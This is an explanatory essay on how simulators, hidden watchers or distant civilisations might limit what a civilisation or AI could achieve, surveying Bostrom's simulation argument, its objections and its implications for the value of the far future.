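# Simulators, hidden watchers and other outside powers as limits on what a civilisation or an AI can achieve

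## What it means for an outside power to limit a civilisation

Writers on the very long-term future usually assume that no one outside our civilisation will interfere with it. If so, a technologically mature civilisation, one that has developed nearly all the technology that physical law allows, can use all the matter and energy it can reach, limited only by physics and its own mistakes. The same is true of an AI in sole control of such a civilisation. An outside power would be a further limit. An outside power is any agent that is much more capable than humanity and that humanity did not create. It could be someone running our world as a computer simulation, someone secretly watching us from inside our universe, or a very distant civilisation. Nobody has observed one. The arguments for taking outside powers seriously come from philosophy, cosmology and decision theory, as does most of the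 disagreement about what, if anything, to do about them.

### The prize if nobody else is there

The reachable universe is the region that probes leaving Earth could ever reach. It is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so nothing sent today, not even light, will ever reach a sufficiently distant galaxy. The limit for light is the integral of c/a(t) from now to the infinite future, where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space relative to today. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives a distance of about 16.6 billion light years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), gets 16.5 billion and estimates that a sphere of that radius holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the same boundary at a redshift of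 about 1.8, so most galaxies in an image like the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

Real probes would travel slower than light and reach fewer galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that probes launched at 99% of light speed could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies, at 80% about 760 million, and at 50% about 116 million. Their counts are well below Ord's partly because they included only bright galaxies and partly because their probes coast, so cosmic expansion gradually slows them. Assuming a swarm of solar collectors built from the material of Mercury and a 30-gram self-copying machine in each probe, they found that six hours of the Sun's output would power even the most energy-intensive of their launch schemes. With a 500-tonne machine instead, the time rises to about 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

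In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) estimated that this kind of reach would allow at least about 10^85 computational operations, or about 10^58 human lives. The lives would be those of emulations, human minds run on computers by simulating the brain in detail. To estimate the operations, he took the number of stars within reach and assumed that each was surrounded by a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures most of a star's light. He assumed that this power would run computers near the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit, and multiplied by how long a typical star shines. To convert operations into lives, he assumed that one emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, or about 10^27 over a hundred subjective years, and divided the total by that figure (the passage appears in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*).

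The move from biological to digital lives accounts for most of the estimate's size. For biological humans, Bostrom assumed that a tenth of stars have a planet that is or could become habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with each person living a century. That makes 10^16 lives per planet. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) reports his total as at least 10^35 lives, leaving out space habitats and other additions, which implies roughly 10^20 stars within reach.

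The physical inputs to these estimates are deliberately low. Erasing a bit takes less energy when the surroundings are colder, and Ord points out that if a civilisation waited about 1.4 trillion years, the background temperature would fall from today's 2.7 K to around 10^-30 K. In theory, that would multiply the available computation by roughly 10^30, though he doubts that hardware could work reliably in such cold and notes that other physicists have questioned the whole approach. The less certain assumptions are that emulations are possible, that they count as lives, and that someone would want to fill the stars with them. Newberry also warns that Bostrom's figures estimate how many people could exist, not how many to expect.

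Bostrom's total assumes that the observable universe contains no extraterrestrial civilisations, and Ord works out most of his limits for an otherwise lifeless universe. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes his "wise singleton" as an agent that is patient, alert to existential risks, internally coordinated and without opponents. Such an agent would need surprisingly little to take over much of the accessible universe, and Bostrom thinks present human intelligence would be enough. If an outside power existed, however, the agent might not be without opponents.

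### Three kinds of outside power

A simulator has the most complete control. If the simulation hypothesis is true, our world is a computation run by someone who can in principle set its laws, edit its contents and decide how long it lasts. The best-known reason for giving the hypothesis any weight is Bostrom's simulation argument, which concludes that one of three claims is true, the third being that we almost certainly live in a simulation. A simulator might still choose not to interfere. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that the purpose of a simulation might require the simulator to leave it alone. He compares parents who hope that their child will take over the family farm and who could legally inject a serum that guarantees it. They might refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy and still care a great deal about what the child chooses. If that is right,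 people who see no sign of intervention in their world can infer rather little about whether anyone could intervene.

A watcher lives inside our universe, observes us, conceals itself and could intervene. Unlike a simulator, it is subject to the same physics as we are, so it cannot suspend the speed-of-light limit or rewrite the past, and it needs machines nearby to stop a launch. Its advantage is a head start, possibly a huge one. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from any of about 2.5 million galaxies. In the most familiar version of the idea, the zoo hypothesis, extraterrestrial civilisations know of us and deliberately leave us alone.

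With a distant civilisation, distance itself settles what it can do. Take one that exists at our own cosmic time. On Ord's figures, nothing it does from now on can ever affect Earth unless it lies within about 16.5 billion light years. Out to about 33 billion it could still matter, since the region it can affect overlaps with the region Earth can affect and it may occupy galaxies that Earth's descendants would otherwise have settled. Beyond that, nothing it does from now on can touch anything that humanity will ever touch. (A civilisation that began much earlier has a longer reach.)

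An outside power can still matter then, because the two sides can reason about each other. Bostrom describes how a power might influence places it does not control. Within its own region, it treats things that agents elsewhere care about better or worse depending on how it thinks those agents behave. Suppose humans care about the welfare of all sentient beings, and a remote civilisation treats the beings in its region better if it predicts that humans will behave well in theirs. Humans who work this out may have a reason to take that civilisation's wishes into account, even though the two never communicate. Bostrom counts both galactic civilisations and simulators as possible members of a "cosmic host", his term for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale.

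These powers would limit a civilisation to very different degrees. A simulator who switched off the program would prevent all of the 10^58 future lives that Bostrom estimates are possible. A rival that reached 99.9% of the reachable universe first would still leave room for about 10^55 of them, which hardly changes the case for caring about the far future.

### Fixed and conditional limits

A fixed limit is one that an outside power imposes whatever a civilisation does. A park keeper imposes a fixed limit by locking the gates at dusk, however visitors behave. A conditional limit depends on how the civilisation behaves, and it may be a penalty or a reward as well as a barrier. A library imposes a conditional limit when it stops lending to people who keep their books too long.

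Both fixed and conditional limits can change plans. Someone who knows about the park gates comes earlier, and a civilisation that expected permanent confinement to one galaxy would have little reason to build intergalactic probes. But a fixed limit gives no one a reason to behave differently *towards the power*. The keeper locks the gates at the same hour whether or not a visitor picks up litter, so the gates give the visitor no reason to pick it up. With a conditional limit, the power responds differently to different acts, and anyone choosing between those acts should take that into account.

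A conditional limit can be worth obeying even when it is unlikely to exist, if obeying it means giving up little. Imagine a watcher that stops any civilisation that sets out for other galaxies before it has lived peacefully for a million years. Ord estimates that a million-year delay would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, or one in 5,000, out of reach. He uses such numbers to show that delay is worthwhile if it makes the launch even slightly safer. By the same arithmetic, waiting is worthwhile here if it raises the chance of reaching the remaining galaxies by more than about one in 5,000. This holds only if no equally likely power punishes civilisations for waiting. A one-in-5,000 chance of a permanent ban on leaving the galaxy would not come close to justifying obedience, because obeying would mean giving up nearly all the reachable galaxies.

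The three kinds of power do not divide neatly into those that impose fixed limits and those that impose conditional ones. A simulator might have a fixed budget of computing time and also tend to end runs whose inhabitants do something it dislikes. A distant civilisation imposes a fixed limit on its neighbours if it fills the space it reaches first, and a conditional limit if it would share a border region with peaceful arrivals.

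### Degrees of belief and rules for choosing

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the act will lead to it. Newberry estimates that a humanity which settled the Solar System to its full capacity could look forward to about 10^27 lives. Someone who thinks this has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening should still count it as 10^21 lives in expectation. Small credences in outside powers become important through the same multiplication. The main weakness of this method is that the result depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to estimate well.

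Part of the difficulty is deciding what a person may infer from her own existence, and there are two main proposals. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random member of the observers who actually exist in some chosen group. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she should treat her existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number.

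Suppose an experimenter flips a fair coin and creates one person, in room 1, if it lands heads, or ten people, one in each of rooms 1 to 10, if it lands tails. A woman wakes in one of the rooms, knowing the set-up but unable to see the number on her door. Under SSA, with everyone in the experiment as the group, her credence in tails is 1/2, since somebody would have woken up either way. Under SIA it is 10/11, because tails creates ten times as many observers. She then opens the door and finds that she is in room 1. This was certain on heads but had a one-in-ten chance on tails, so her credence in tails drops to 1/11 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA.

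The same disagreement applies to outside powers. A universe full of simulated people, or one large enough to contain many advanced civilisations, has far more observers than a small universe with few civilisations, and SIA favours it for that reason alone. Bostrom lists SIA among the considerations that raise the probability of a cosmic host, but notes that other theories reject it. SSA is difficult to apply because someone has to choose the group, and it is far from obvious whether simulated and unsimulated people belong in the same one.

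The remaining tool concerns choice. On causal decision theory, one should judge an act by what it causes, while on evidential decision theory, one should judge it by how good the world probably is, given that one performs it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the two theories lead to different choices. A predictor that is right 99% of the time puts $1,000 in a clear box. It also puts $1 million in a closed box if it has predicted that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The player may take the closed box alone or both boxes.

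On the evidential view, the player should take one box, because doing so has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. On the causal view, the player's choice can't change whether the money is already there, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case.

Causal and evidential decision theorists both take account of how a simulator or watcher will respond to what it observes, because the civilisation's behaviour causes the response. They disagree about a power that has already acted on a prediction, or that acts where no signal from Earth will ever arrive. A causal decision theorist sees no reason to oblige such a power, since doing so changes nothing. An evidential decision theorist may see a strong reason, even if the predictor is not very good. With the sums of money in Newcomb's problem,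 taking one box has the higher evidential expected value as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

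## The argument that we may live in a simulation

Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003 in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, concludes that at least one of three claims is true: (1) almost no civilisations at our stage survive to technological maturity, (2) almost no mature civilisations run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or (3) we almost certainly live in a simulation. Anyone who believes one of the first two claims can accept the argument and still reject the simulation hypothesis. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) calls the argument "basically sound" but says only that the hypothesis has a "substantial probability".

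Older puzzles about whether an evil demon might be deceiving us begin with doubt and ask how anyone could remove it, whereas Bostrom begins with what most educated people already believe about physics and computers and argues that these beliefs give us a reason to change our minds about where we are. The argument depends on how many people live in simulations. If we knew that only a handful of people in an enormous universe did, we could not be certain that we weren't among them, but we would have no reason to take the idea seriously. The argument also depends on three premises: that minds can run on computers, that mature civilisations would have enough computing power to run vast numbers of simulated histories, and that people who cannot tell whether they live in a simulation should divide their credence evenly among the places they might be.

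### Minds that run on computers

Philosophers call the first premise substrate independence. On this view, whether something has conscious experiences depends on how its parts process information, and silicon could support such experiences as well as nerve cells do. Bostrom's argument requires only that a computer would have experiences like ours if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses.

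Many people doubt that simulated people could be conscious. The philosopher John Searle observed that a computer simulation of a storm leaves everyone dry, and a simulation of a brain may likewise feel nothing. Defenders reply that wetness depends on water, whereas thinking may depend only on how the parts of a system affect one another, which a detailed simulation preserves. They often imagine a surgeon who replaces someone's neurons one at a time with chips that work exactly the same way. The patient's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to say at which chip the experience would stop. This makes the premise plausible but doesn't prove it, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. Harris, who accepts the premise for the sake of argument in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, thinks it unclear whether we could ever know that simulated people were conscious.

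If computers cannot be conscious, we are not programs, because we are conscious. But our world might still not be real in the ordinary sense. Bostrom's website, *The Simulation Argument*, summarises a paper by the philosopher Barry Dainton as arguing that there may be a strong likelihood that we live simulated lives even then. For example, a machine could feed artificial experiences to a living brain. But somebody would have to grow and maintain each brain, so the huge numbers in the next premise would not automatically apply.

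### The cost of simulating a history

An ancestor simulation is a simulation of a civilisation's own past, or some variation on it, detailed enough for the people in it to be conscious. Bostrom estimated that simulating all the human thought that has ever taken place would need between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. The range is wide mainly because estimates for one brain run from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. He cited a rough figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Even if each history needed 10^36 operations, such a computer could run one every second with a millionth of its capacity, or about 30 million a year. If that estimate were a thousand times too low, the same share of capacity could still run about 30,000 a year. A mature civilisation might have many such computers.

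These figures are only for simulating the brains. Simulating every particle in the universe would take vastly more computing power and may be impossible, but Bostrom points out that the surroundings need only look real to the people inside. A simulator could leave out distant galaxies until someone built a telescope, fill in microscopic detail when someone looked, and edit the memory of anyone who noticed a mistake. He therefore thinks physical calculations that assume a complete simulation, such as the astrophysicist Franco Vazza's in 2025, do not address his argument.

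### From a fraction to three alternatives

Let f_p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach technological maturity, f_I the fraction of mature civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs. If every history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of all people with human-like experiences who live in simulations is

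f_sim = (f_p × f_I × N) / (f_p × f_I × N + 1).

The product f_p × f_I × N is the average number of simulated histories for each unsimulated one. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred reaches maturity, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million. The product is then 100, so 100/101 of people, or about 99%, live in simulations.

For this fraction to be small, f_p × f_I must be small enough to offset the enormous N. With a million simulations per interested civilisation, f_p × f_I would have to fall to one in a million before even half of all people lived outside simulations, and with a trillion, to one in a trillion. So either f_p is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one. These are Bostrom's three alternatives, except that his third is about us rather than people in general. Getting from a claim about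 people in general to one about us requires the premise about dividing credence.

Evidence about one alternative therefore changes how likely the others are. Bostrom notes that if we discovered a danger that destroyed practically every advancing civilisation, the first alternative would become more likely and the other two less likely. If our own civilisation came close to maturity with no such danger in sight, the opposite would happen.

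The formula contains a mistake, which *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) reports and tries to repair. The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations and civilisations that don't have the same average number of people before maturity. A universe might contain two civilisations, one that dies out after 100 trillion people have lived in it, and one that reaches maturity after 100 billion people and then simulates its history nine times. Half the civilisations reach maturity and run nine simulations each, so the formula gives the fraction of people who are simulated as 4.5/5.5, or 82%. But only 900 billion of the 101 trillion people are simulated, less than 1%.

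The first repair assumes that civilisations that run few or no simulations have, on average, no more than a million times as many people before maturity as the others. Bostrom and Kulczycki show that the three alternatives still follow under this assumption. If simulating civilisations typically have 100 billion people before maturity, roughly the number of humans born so far, the rest would need to average more than 10^17 to break the assumption. A population of 20 billion would take 100 million years to produce that many people, and by then we would expect a species like ours to have died out or reached maturity.

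The second repair uses what we know about our place in history. Suppose everyone is ranked by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor, and a man finds he is number one billion. Each history contains at most one person with that rank, whatever its population, so he can ask how many histories are simulated rather than how many people are. If the first two alternatives are false, nearly all histories are simulated.

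Wehr (2017) claims to have found serious errors in both repairs while trying to formalise them in predicate logic. He corrects the errors, but his larger complaint is that vague phrases about magnitude make the conclusion sound more impressive than it is. That seems fair for the first two alternatives. A civilisation could have a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching maturity and, if it did, a one-in-a-thousand chance of being interested in running simulations. Neither chance sounds like "almost none", but together they would offset a million simulations.

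Both repairs also assume that the number of people is finite. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people might live inside simulations and infinitely many outside, in which case the fraction living in simulations would have no definite value. Bostrom suggests drawing a sphere around a point in base reality, calculating the fraction within it, and finding the value that fraction approaches as the sphere grows.

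### Would anyone run them?

Harris argues for the second alternative, that f_I is close to zero. Suppose that a mature civilisation creates simulated people, who create simulated people of their own, and so on. Every layer ultimately runs on finite computers in base reality, so at some point those computers will run out of capacity, or someone in a lower layer will shut down a simulation that has started to create others. The philosopher Preston Greene had already pointed out in 2020 that creating ancestor simulations could therefore get one's own world switched off.

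Harris adds that no civilisation can be sure it is in base reality, so every civilisation has this reason not to create simulations. It is a stronger reason than states have to cut carbon emissions, because a state that cuts emissions bears the cost whatever others do, while a civilisation that creates no simulations at least avoids provoking its own simulators. Harris also thinks a civilisation that has survived long enough to build such computers probably takes threats to its survival seriously.

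The weakness of this argument is that abstention would have to be nearly universal. Bostrom replies on *The Simulation Argument* that a tiny fraction of mature civilisations might care more about creating simulations than about this risk, or that a few of their members might go ahead against everyone else's interests. By his formula, if one civilisation in a hundred reaches maturity and one mature civilisation in ten thousand runs a billion simulations, there are still a thousand simulated histories for each unsimulated one.

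Harris's argument also tends to undermine itself. If every civilisation found it convincing, there would be hardly any simulations, and each civilisation could conclude that it was probably in base reality and had little to fear from creating some. Greene had noticed this instability. So the danger may well reduce the number of simulations, but it gives little reason to think the number would be close to zero.

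### Dividing credence evenly

Bostrom's "bland indifference principle" says that if we know only that a fraction x of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, our credence that we live in one should be x. If we learned that the fraction was 99%, he says, each of us should be 99% confident of living in a simulation. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that 60% of people carry and that has no noticeable effects. Someone who has never taken a test for it should be 60% confident of having it.

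One objection is that we might be an early generation, living before anybody has built the simulations. Bostrom agrees that this is possible, but nobody inside a simulation can tell that they aren't in that position. If everyone who seems to live before the invention of simulations guesses that they are in base reality, almost all of them will be wrong.

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) raises a more serious objection. He is willing to suppose that most human-like beings will be "Sims", his word for conscious simulated people, but denies that this obliges anyone to think they are probably a Sim. He first shows that an unrestricted rule of dividing probability evenly among possibilities leads to contradictions.

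Suppose a woman knows that more than 90% of human-like beings are Sims. She also knows that last night she stubbed her toe while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and that hardly anyone else has ever had an experience like it. Weatherson invents the word "suman" for a being who is either a human with such an experience or a Sim without one. As hardly anyone has had the experience, almost all Sims are sumans, and at least 85% of human-like beings are sumans. The woman does not know whether she is a Sim or whether she is a suman. If she applies the rule to both, she must be at least 90% confident that she is a Sim, at least 85% confident that she is a suman, and so at least 75% confident that she is both. Since a Sim who is a suman has not had the experience, she would have to be at least 75% confident that last night did not happen as she remembers it.

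The obvious reply is that "suman" is an artificial category and that her memory of last night is evidence about whether she belongs to it. Weatherson accepts this but asks why her evidence should have no bearing on whether she is human. He offers two ways it might. Some philosophers hold that seeing a dagger gives a person different evidence from having a matching experience in a simulation, even if she could not tell the two apart. Others, following W. V. O. Quine, take evidence to be the stimulation of sense organs, so a Sim without eyes cannot have the evidence that a human has. If either view is right, the DNA comparison fails, because the woman has something like a test result. He adds that having no reason to think the evidence favours one side is different from having a reason to think it favours neither.

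Bostrom replied in 2005 that Weatherson had misread the principle. Thomas (2024) reports in *Simulation Expectation* that the philosopher David Chalmers has answered the point about eyes. Chalmers argues that if we have always lived in a detailed simulation, our word "eyes" refers to whatever people in our world see with, so we have eyes whether or not our world is a simulation. This argument works better for eyes and hands than for distant galaxies, which a simulator could leave out.

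Weatherson's suman example does show that the rule must be restricted to cases where a person's evidence does not favour one possibility over another. Whether simulated and unsimulated people have the same evidence is a much older dispute in the theory of knowledge, and the simulation argument cannot settle it. Weatherson concludes only that a woman who knows that most human-like beings are Sims is *permitted* to be confident that she is human. If Sims exist in the numbers supposed, most of those who are confident of this will be wrong. He would have to say that the ones who are right have better evidence, although they cannot tell that they do.

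Another objection is that the rule of dividing our credence evenly can lead to absurd conclusions. On some theories of the cosmos, random fluctuations in the very distant future will produce more brains with experiences like ours than evolution does. The rule then seems to imply that we are such brains, floating briefly in empty space. Lyle Crawford concluded that there is a mistake somewhere in the reasoning behind the simulation argument. Bostrom, on *The Simulation Argument*, blames the cosmological theories instead, and says that most cosmologists now also treat this result as a reason to reject theories that imply it.

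Even division also becomes less convincing as the observers become less alike. Bostrom therefore concentrates on ancestor simulations, because it is unclear whether we should count simulated creatures whose experiences are nothing like ours. He also thinks very famous people may have slightly more reason than others to suspect they are in a simulation. Simulators might simulate outstanding individuals in full and everyone around them only sketchily, so an unusually large share of conscious lives would be famous ones. By the same reasoning, an uneventful life would be weak evidence against living in one of these partial simulations, though Thomas notes that a simulation of a whole world would include many dull lives too.

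### Trusting the evidence about computers

The estimate of 10^42 operations per second relies on physics that we learned by observing our world. If our world is a simulation, we may be unable to infer anything about the computers in base reality from those observations. The argument's conclusion, if true, therefore seems to undermine the evidence used to support it.

Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, makes this objection precise. To show that mature civilisations could run vast numbers of simulations, Bostrom needs our evidence to be good enough for us to know the physical limits of computing. But to apply even division, he needs the same evidence to be too poor for us to know whether we have physical hands. Surely we know at least as much about our hands as about planet-sized computers. If the evidence is good, it should count strongly against our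 being simulated, and if it is poor, nothing supports the large value of N.

Bostrom replies that at least one of the three alternatives probably holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the third alternative is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is reliable and the original reasoning applies.

Birch had already discussed a version of this reply and thought that it preserved too little of the original argument. The reply shows only that we live in a simulation or that one of the three alternatives about civilisations and populations is true. Under the original argument, someone 70% confident that civilisations die out or lose interest was supposed to give at least about 30% credence to living in a simulation, but this weaker conclusion does not require that.

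A variation on the DNA example shows why. Suppose a laboratory announces that 60% of people carry the stretch of DNA, but only non-carriers can trust what the laboratory tells them. A man who hears the announcement knows that if he is not a carrier, 60% of people are. It is not at all clear that he should be 60% confident of being a carrier. Our position is similar, because only people in base reality can trust what physics seems to imply about computers.

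Birch also considers whether a simulated person could work out a lower limit on the computing power available outside the simulation. A computer that simulates other computers must presumably be at least as powerful as they are, so powerful computers in our world would imply powerful ones outside it. But we have never seen a planet-sized computer. Our simulators would only have to make it look as if physics allowed one, and they could do that with little computing power by simulating a few people's experiences. So such machines might be impossible in base reality, and simulated people might be rare.

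This is a good objection to the step from Bostrom's estimates to a particular credence, and the reply in his FAQ does not answer it. The objection leaves the three alternatives largely intact.

### Starting from base reality

Thomas tries to meet the objection with an argument that doesn't require evidence that most people live in simulations, as the usual version does. He asks how many simulated people I should expect for each unsimulated one if I am in base reality. On that assumption, my evidence about physics and computers is reliable, so I can use it to answer the question. He then proves that the odds that I live in a simulation are at least as high as this expected ratio, provided that I have no other evidence that bears much on whether I do.

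In his example, a woman considers what she would believe if she were certain that she was in base reality. She would give a probability of 90% to there being no simulated people like her, and 10% to there being 100 of them for each unsimulated person. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, which is 10. There are now three possibilities for her to compare:

| Possibility | Relative probability |
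|---|---|
| Nobody runs simulations, and she is in base reality | 9 |
| Simulations exist, and she is in base reality | 1 |
| Simulations exist, and she is in one | 100 |

The first two are in the ratio 9 to 1, because those are her odds assuming she is in base reality. The last two are in the ratio 1 to 100, because there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one and she divides her credence evenly among them. The odds that she lives in a simulation are therefore 100 to 10, a probability of about 91%. If she had instead started with a 10% credence that most people are simulated, without assuming she was in base reality, the usual version of the argument would have given her a probability of about 10% that she is simulated.

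The example has only 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. If there were a million, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone will run the simulations would give an expected ratio of 1,000 to one. To avoid the conclusion, one would then have to be nearly certain, not just think it probable, that civilisations die out or lose interest.

The argument still needs even division, and it needs a suitable group of people to count. Thomas uses people who live on minor variants of Earth in the twenty-first century. He admits that a more detailed description of the group captures more of our evidence but matches fewer simulated people. For instance, we seem to know that our universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Few simulated worlds would really be like that, since it takes fewer resources to make a small world that merely looks vast. Including real vastness in the description therefore lowers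 the expected ratio, but leaving it out ignores evidence that we are in base reality.

Thomas tentatively answers that we may not know that the universe is vast after all. The way things look, together with the high expected ratio, makes it likely that we are in a simulation where they only look that way. Someone who shares Weatherson's view of evidence need not accept this. But Thomas's argument answers Birch's complaint about computing, so the dispute about evidence is the main remaining obstacle.

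### How confident to be

The astronomer David Kipping reached a much lower figure in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020). He treated Bostrom's first two alternatives as one, since in either case there are no simulations to live in, and gave equal probability to a world where nobody creates simulations and a world where somebody does. In a simplified version with one base reality and N simulated worlds, the calculation is short. If nobody creates simulations, the chance of living in one is zero. If somebody does, it is N/(N + 1). The overall probability is

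½ × 0 + ½ × N/(N + 1),

which is always below one half and gets closer to it as N grows. A million simulations give 49.99995%.

Kipping's answer is close to one half because he started with one half. If he had kept Bostrom's three alternatives separate and given each a probability of one third, the same calculation would have produced about one third. His result is a useful reminder that a large N cannot remove the doubt about whether anyone will create simulations, but it gives no independent reason to choose 50%.

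Kipping and Thomas differ in what they imply about a person who learns that she is in base reality. If simulators would create a million worlds, Kipping's figures imply that her credence that anyone ever creates simulations should drop from one half to about one in a million. The woman in room 1 lowers her credence in tails under SSA for the same reason. Thomas would have her estimate that chance from ordinary evidence about technology and motives. If her estimate were 10%, the odds of living in a simulation would be 100,000 to 1 for someone who did not know whether she was in base reality. Kipping's implication is hard to believe, because being in base reality does not seem to be much evidence about what engineers will build in the distant future. Thomas's method is awkward too, because under it, as under SIA, a small chance of an enormous number of simulated people can outweigh almost any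 other consideration.

They also differ about what we should think if we ever create such simulations ourselves. Kipping found that this would make it very probable that we live in one, since it would rule out the possibility that nobody creates them. Thomas argues that it need not. If simulators never allow simulations inside simulations, anyone who runs one can be certain of being in base reality. But if a base civilisation creates 100 worlds that each create 100 more, 101 worlds contain simulations, about 1% of the total, and 100 of those 101 are themselves simulated. The answer therefore depends on how deeply simulations are nested, and we know nothing about that.

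Few philosophers have estimated the probability that we live in a simulation. Harris cites figures of about 20% from Bostrom's 2005 work and roughly 25% from Chalmers's book *Reality+* (2022). Thomas reads Bostrom as giving a credence of about one-third to the claim that most people live in simulations. In the FAQ, Bostrom says he generally avoids giving a number because it could suggest more precision than he has. He finds that many people who accept the argument think it is obvious which alternative is true, but they disagree about which one. He suspects that most of them are overconfident.

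These figures reflect how people divide their credence among alternatives for which they have little evidence, and none comes from measurement. The estimate of f_I in particular depends on what would motivate a mature civilisation to run simulations. In *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*, a reply posted by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2011), Bostrom wrote that going further would mean thinking about those motives, and that one should be diffident about guessing them but not despair.

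## What a simulation would limit, and the value of the far future

If we live in a simulation, our civilisation may be able to achieve much less than physics seems to allow. The simulators may lack the computing power to let us use all the matter and energy we can see. They may switch the program off early, interfere with it while it runs, or leave out whatever nobody is looking at. People who prioritise the far future over the needs of people alive today usually do so because the future could be enormous, so anything that might shrink it weakens their case.

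### A ceiling on computation

Simulators can save computing power on most of our world because we rarely check the details. Bostrom points out that computers are an exception, because we build them to produce results we can verify independently. A simulation may therefore have to keep track of every logic element in every computer. At present that would take a negligible share of a mature civilisation's computing power, but as our computers improve, it might take more than simulating our brains.

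His estimates suggest the change could be sharp. If people in a simulation built a planet-sized computer and ran it for one second, their simulators would need at least a million times as much computation as it would take to simulate the whole mental history of humanity. Unless the simulators had a shortcut to the results, they would need either a real computer at least as powerful as the simulated one or much more than a second to simulate that second.

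A simulation would limit the total amount of computation done inside it, whatever the speed. People in a simulation can't tell how fast it is running, so a modest computer could slowly work through what a much faster one does inside the program. But Bostrom thinks our descendants could perform 10^85 operations, and a real planet-sized computer running at 10^42 operations per second would need 10^43 seconds to get through them, when only about 4 × 10^17 seconds have passed since the Big Bang.

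This limit is fixed, since a simulator cannot provide computing power it doesn't have, however well its subjects behave. Nobody knows how high the limit is, because all these figures come from physics as we observe it. Birch's objection that computers in base reality might be far more powerful than any we can imagine, or far less powerful, applies here too.

### An early end

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) used the simulations people make now to guess what future ones would be like. He expected some to be for research but perhaps the vast majority for entertainment. His example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that someone from the future can attend as a guest. The program might last one night, or less if the guest got bored, and include only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. A simulated person who knew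 this would have little reason to save for retirement.

Hanson argues that if few simulations last through all of human history, our world is more likely to end soon than it would be if it were not a simulation. This is true even for someone who has very little idea how long a typical simulation lasts.

The main reason to expect short simulations to outnumber long ones is that they need less computing power. The computing power that would run one history for a billion years could run ten million histories for a century each, or even more if later centuries take more computing power to simulate. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, adds that many things we can measure, such as the running times of computer programs and the lifespans of companies, include many short cases and a few long ones. A simulation meant to reproduce a particular history would also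 drift further from it the longer it ran. Simulators might also find our period especially interesting, because what happens just before a civilisation spreads into space could shape everything afterwards.

Bostrom wrote on a mailing list in March 2001 that simulators would probably often end simulations when their inhabitants became "posthuman", his word at the time for technologically mature, because the simulations would then need much more computing power. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could bring that moment forward by building computers on a planetary scale. If the inhabitants began running simulations of their own, the computing power needed could grow uncontrollably. Tomasik quotes a calculation by Jenkins (2006) in which each civilisation runs a million simulations, each containing a civilisation that does the same. After 16 generations there would be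 10^96 simulations, ten thousand times the number of bits that the physicist Seth Lloyd thought the whole universe could use for computing.

Hanson took a similar view on the same list. He was willing to believe that any one simulation had only a very small chance of continuing until its inhabitants began large simulations of their own. Robert Bradbury asked in reply what would happen if the purpose was to see how many ways civilisations fail at around that point, or how often they get through it. To find out, researchers would have to keep their simulations running into the computationally demanding period. But they could stop soon afterwards, so Bradbury's point gives us more hope of surviving the transition than of lasting billions of years after it.

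Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, notes that a tiny but constant yearly probability of shutdown reduces the expected value of the distant future much more than that of the near future. If the probability were one in a million per year, we could expect the simulation to last another million years. A probe travelling to the Andromeda galaxy at close to the speed of light would take about 2.5 million years, and the chance that the simulation was still running when it arrived would be only 8%. The chance of the simulation lasting a billion years would be about one in 10^434.

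Nobody knows the true shutdown rate, and it might be zero. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it is zero should still count half the value of a future without shutdowns, and half of an astronomical number is still astronomical. So the possibility of a constant shutdown risk reduces the expected value of the far future much less than certainty about it would.

### Intervention

A simulator could also leave the program running and change what happens in it. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) suggests that a simulator might be able to pause our world without our noticing, go back to an earlier point and change a few things, or alter the laws of nature. Bostrom imagines smaller repairs, such as rerunning the last few seconds to prevent an error that someone has noticed. A simulator who wanted to keep us in the Solar System could make every interstellar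 probe fail, and we would probably attribute the failures to engineering faults.

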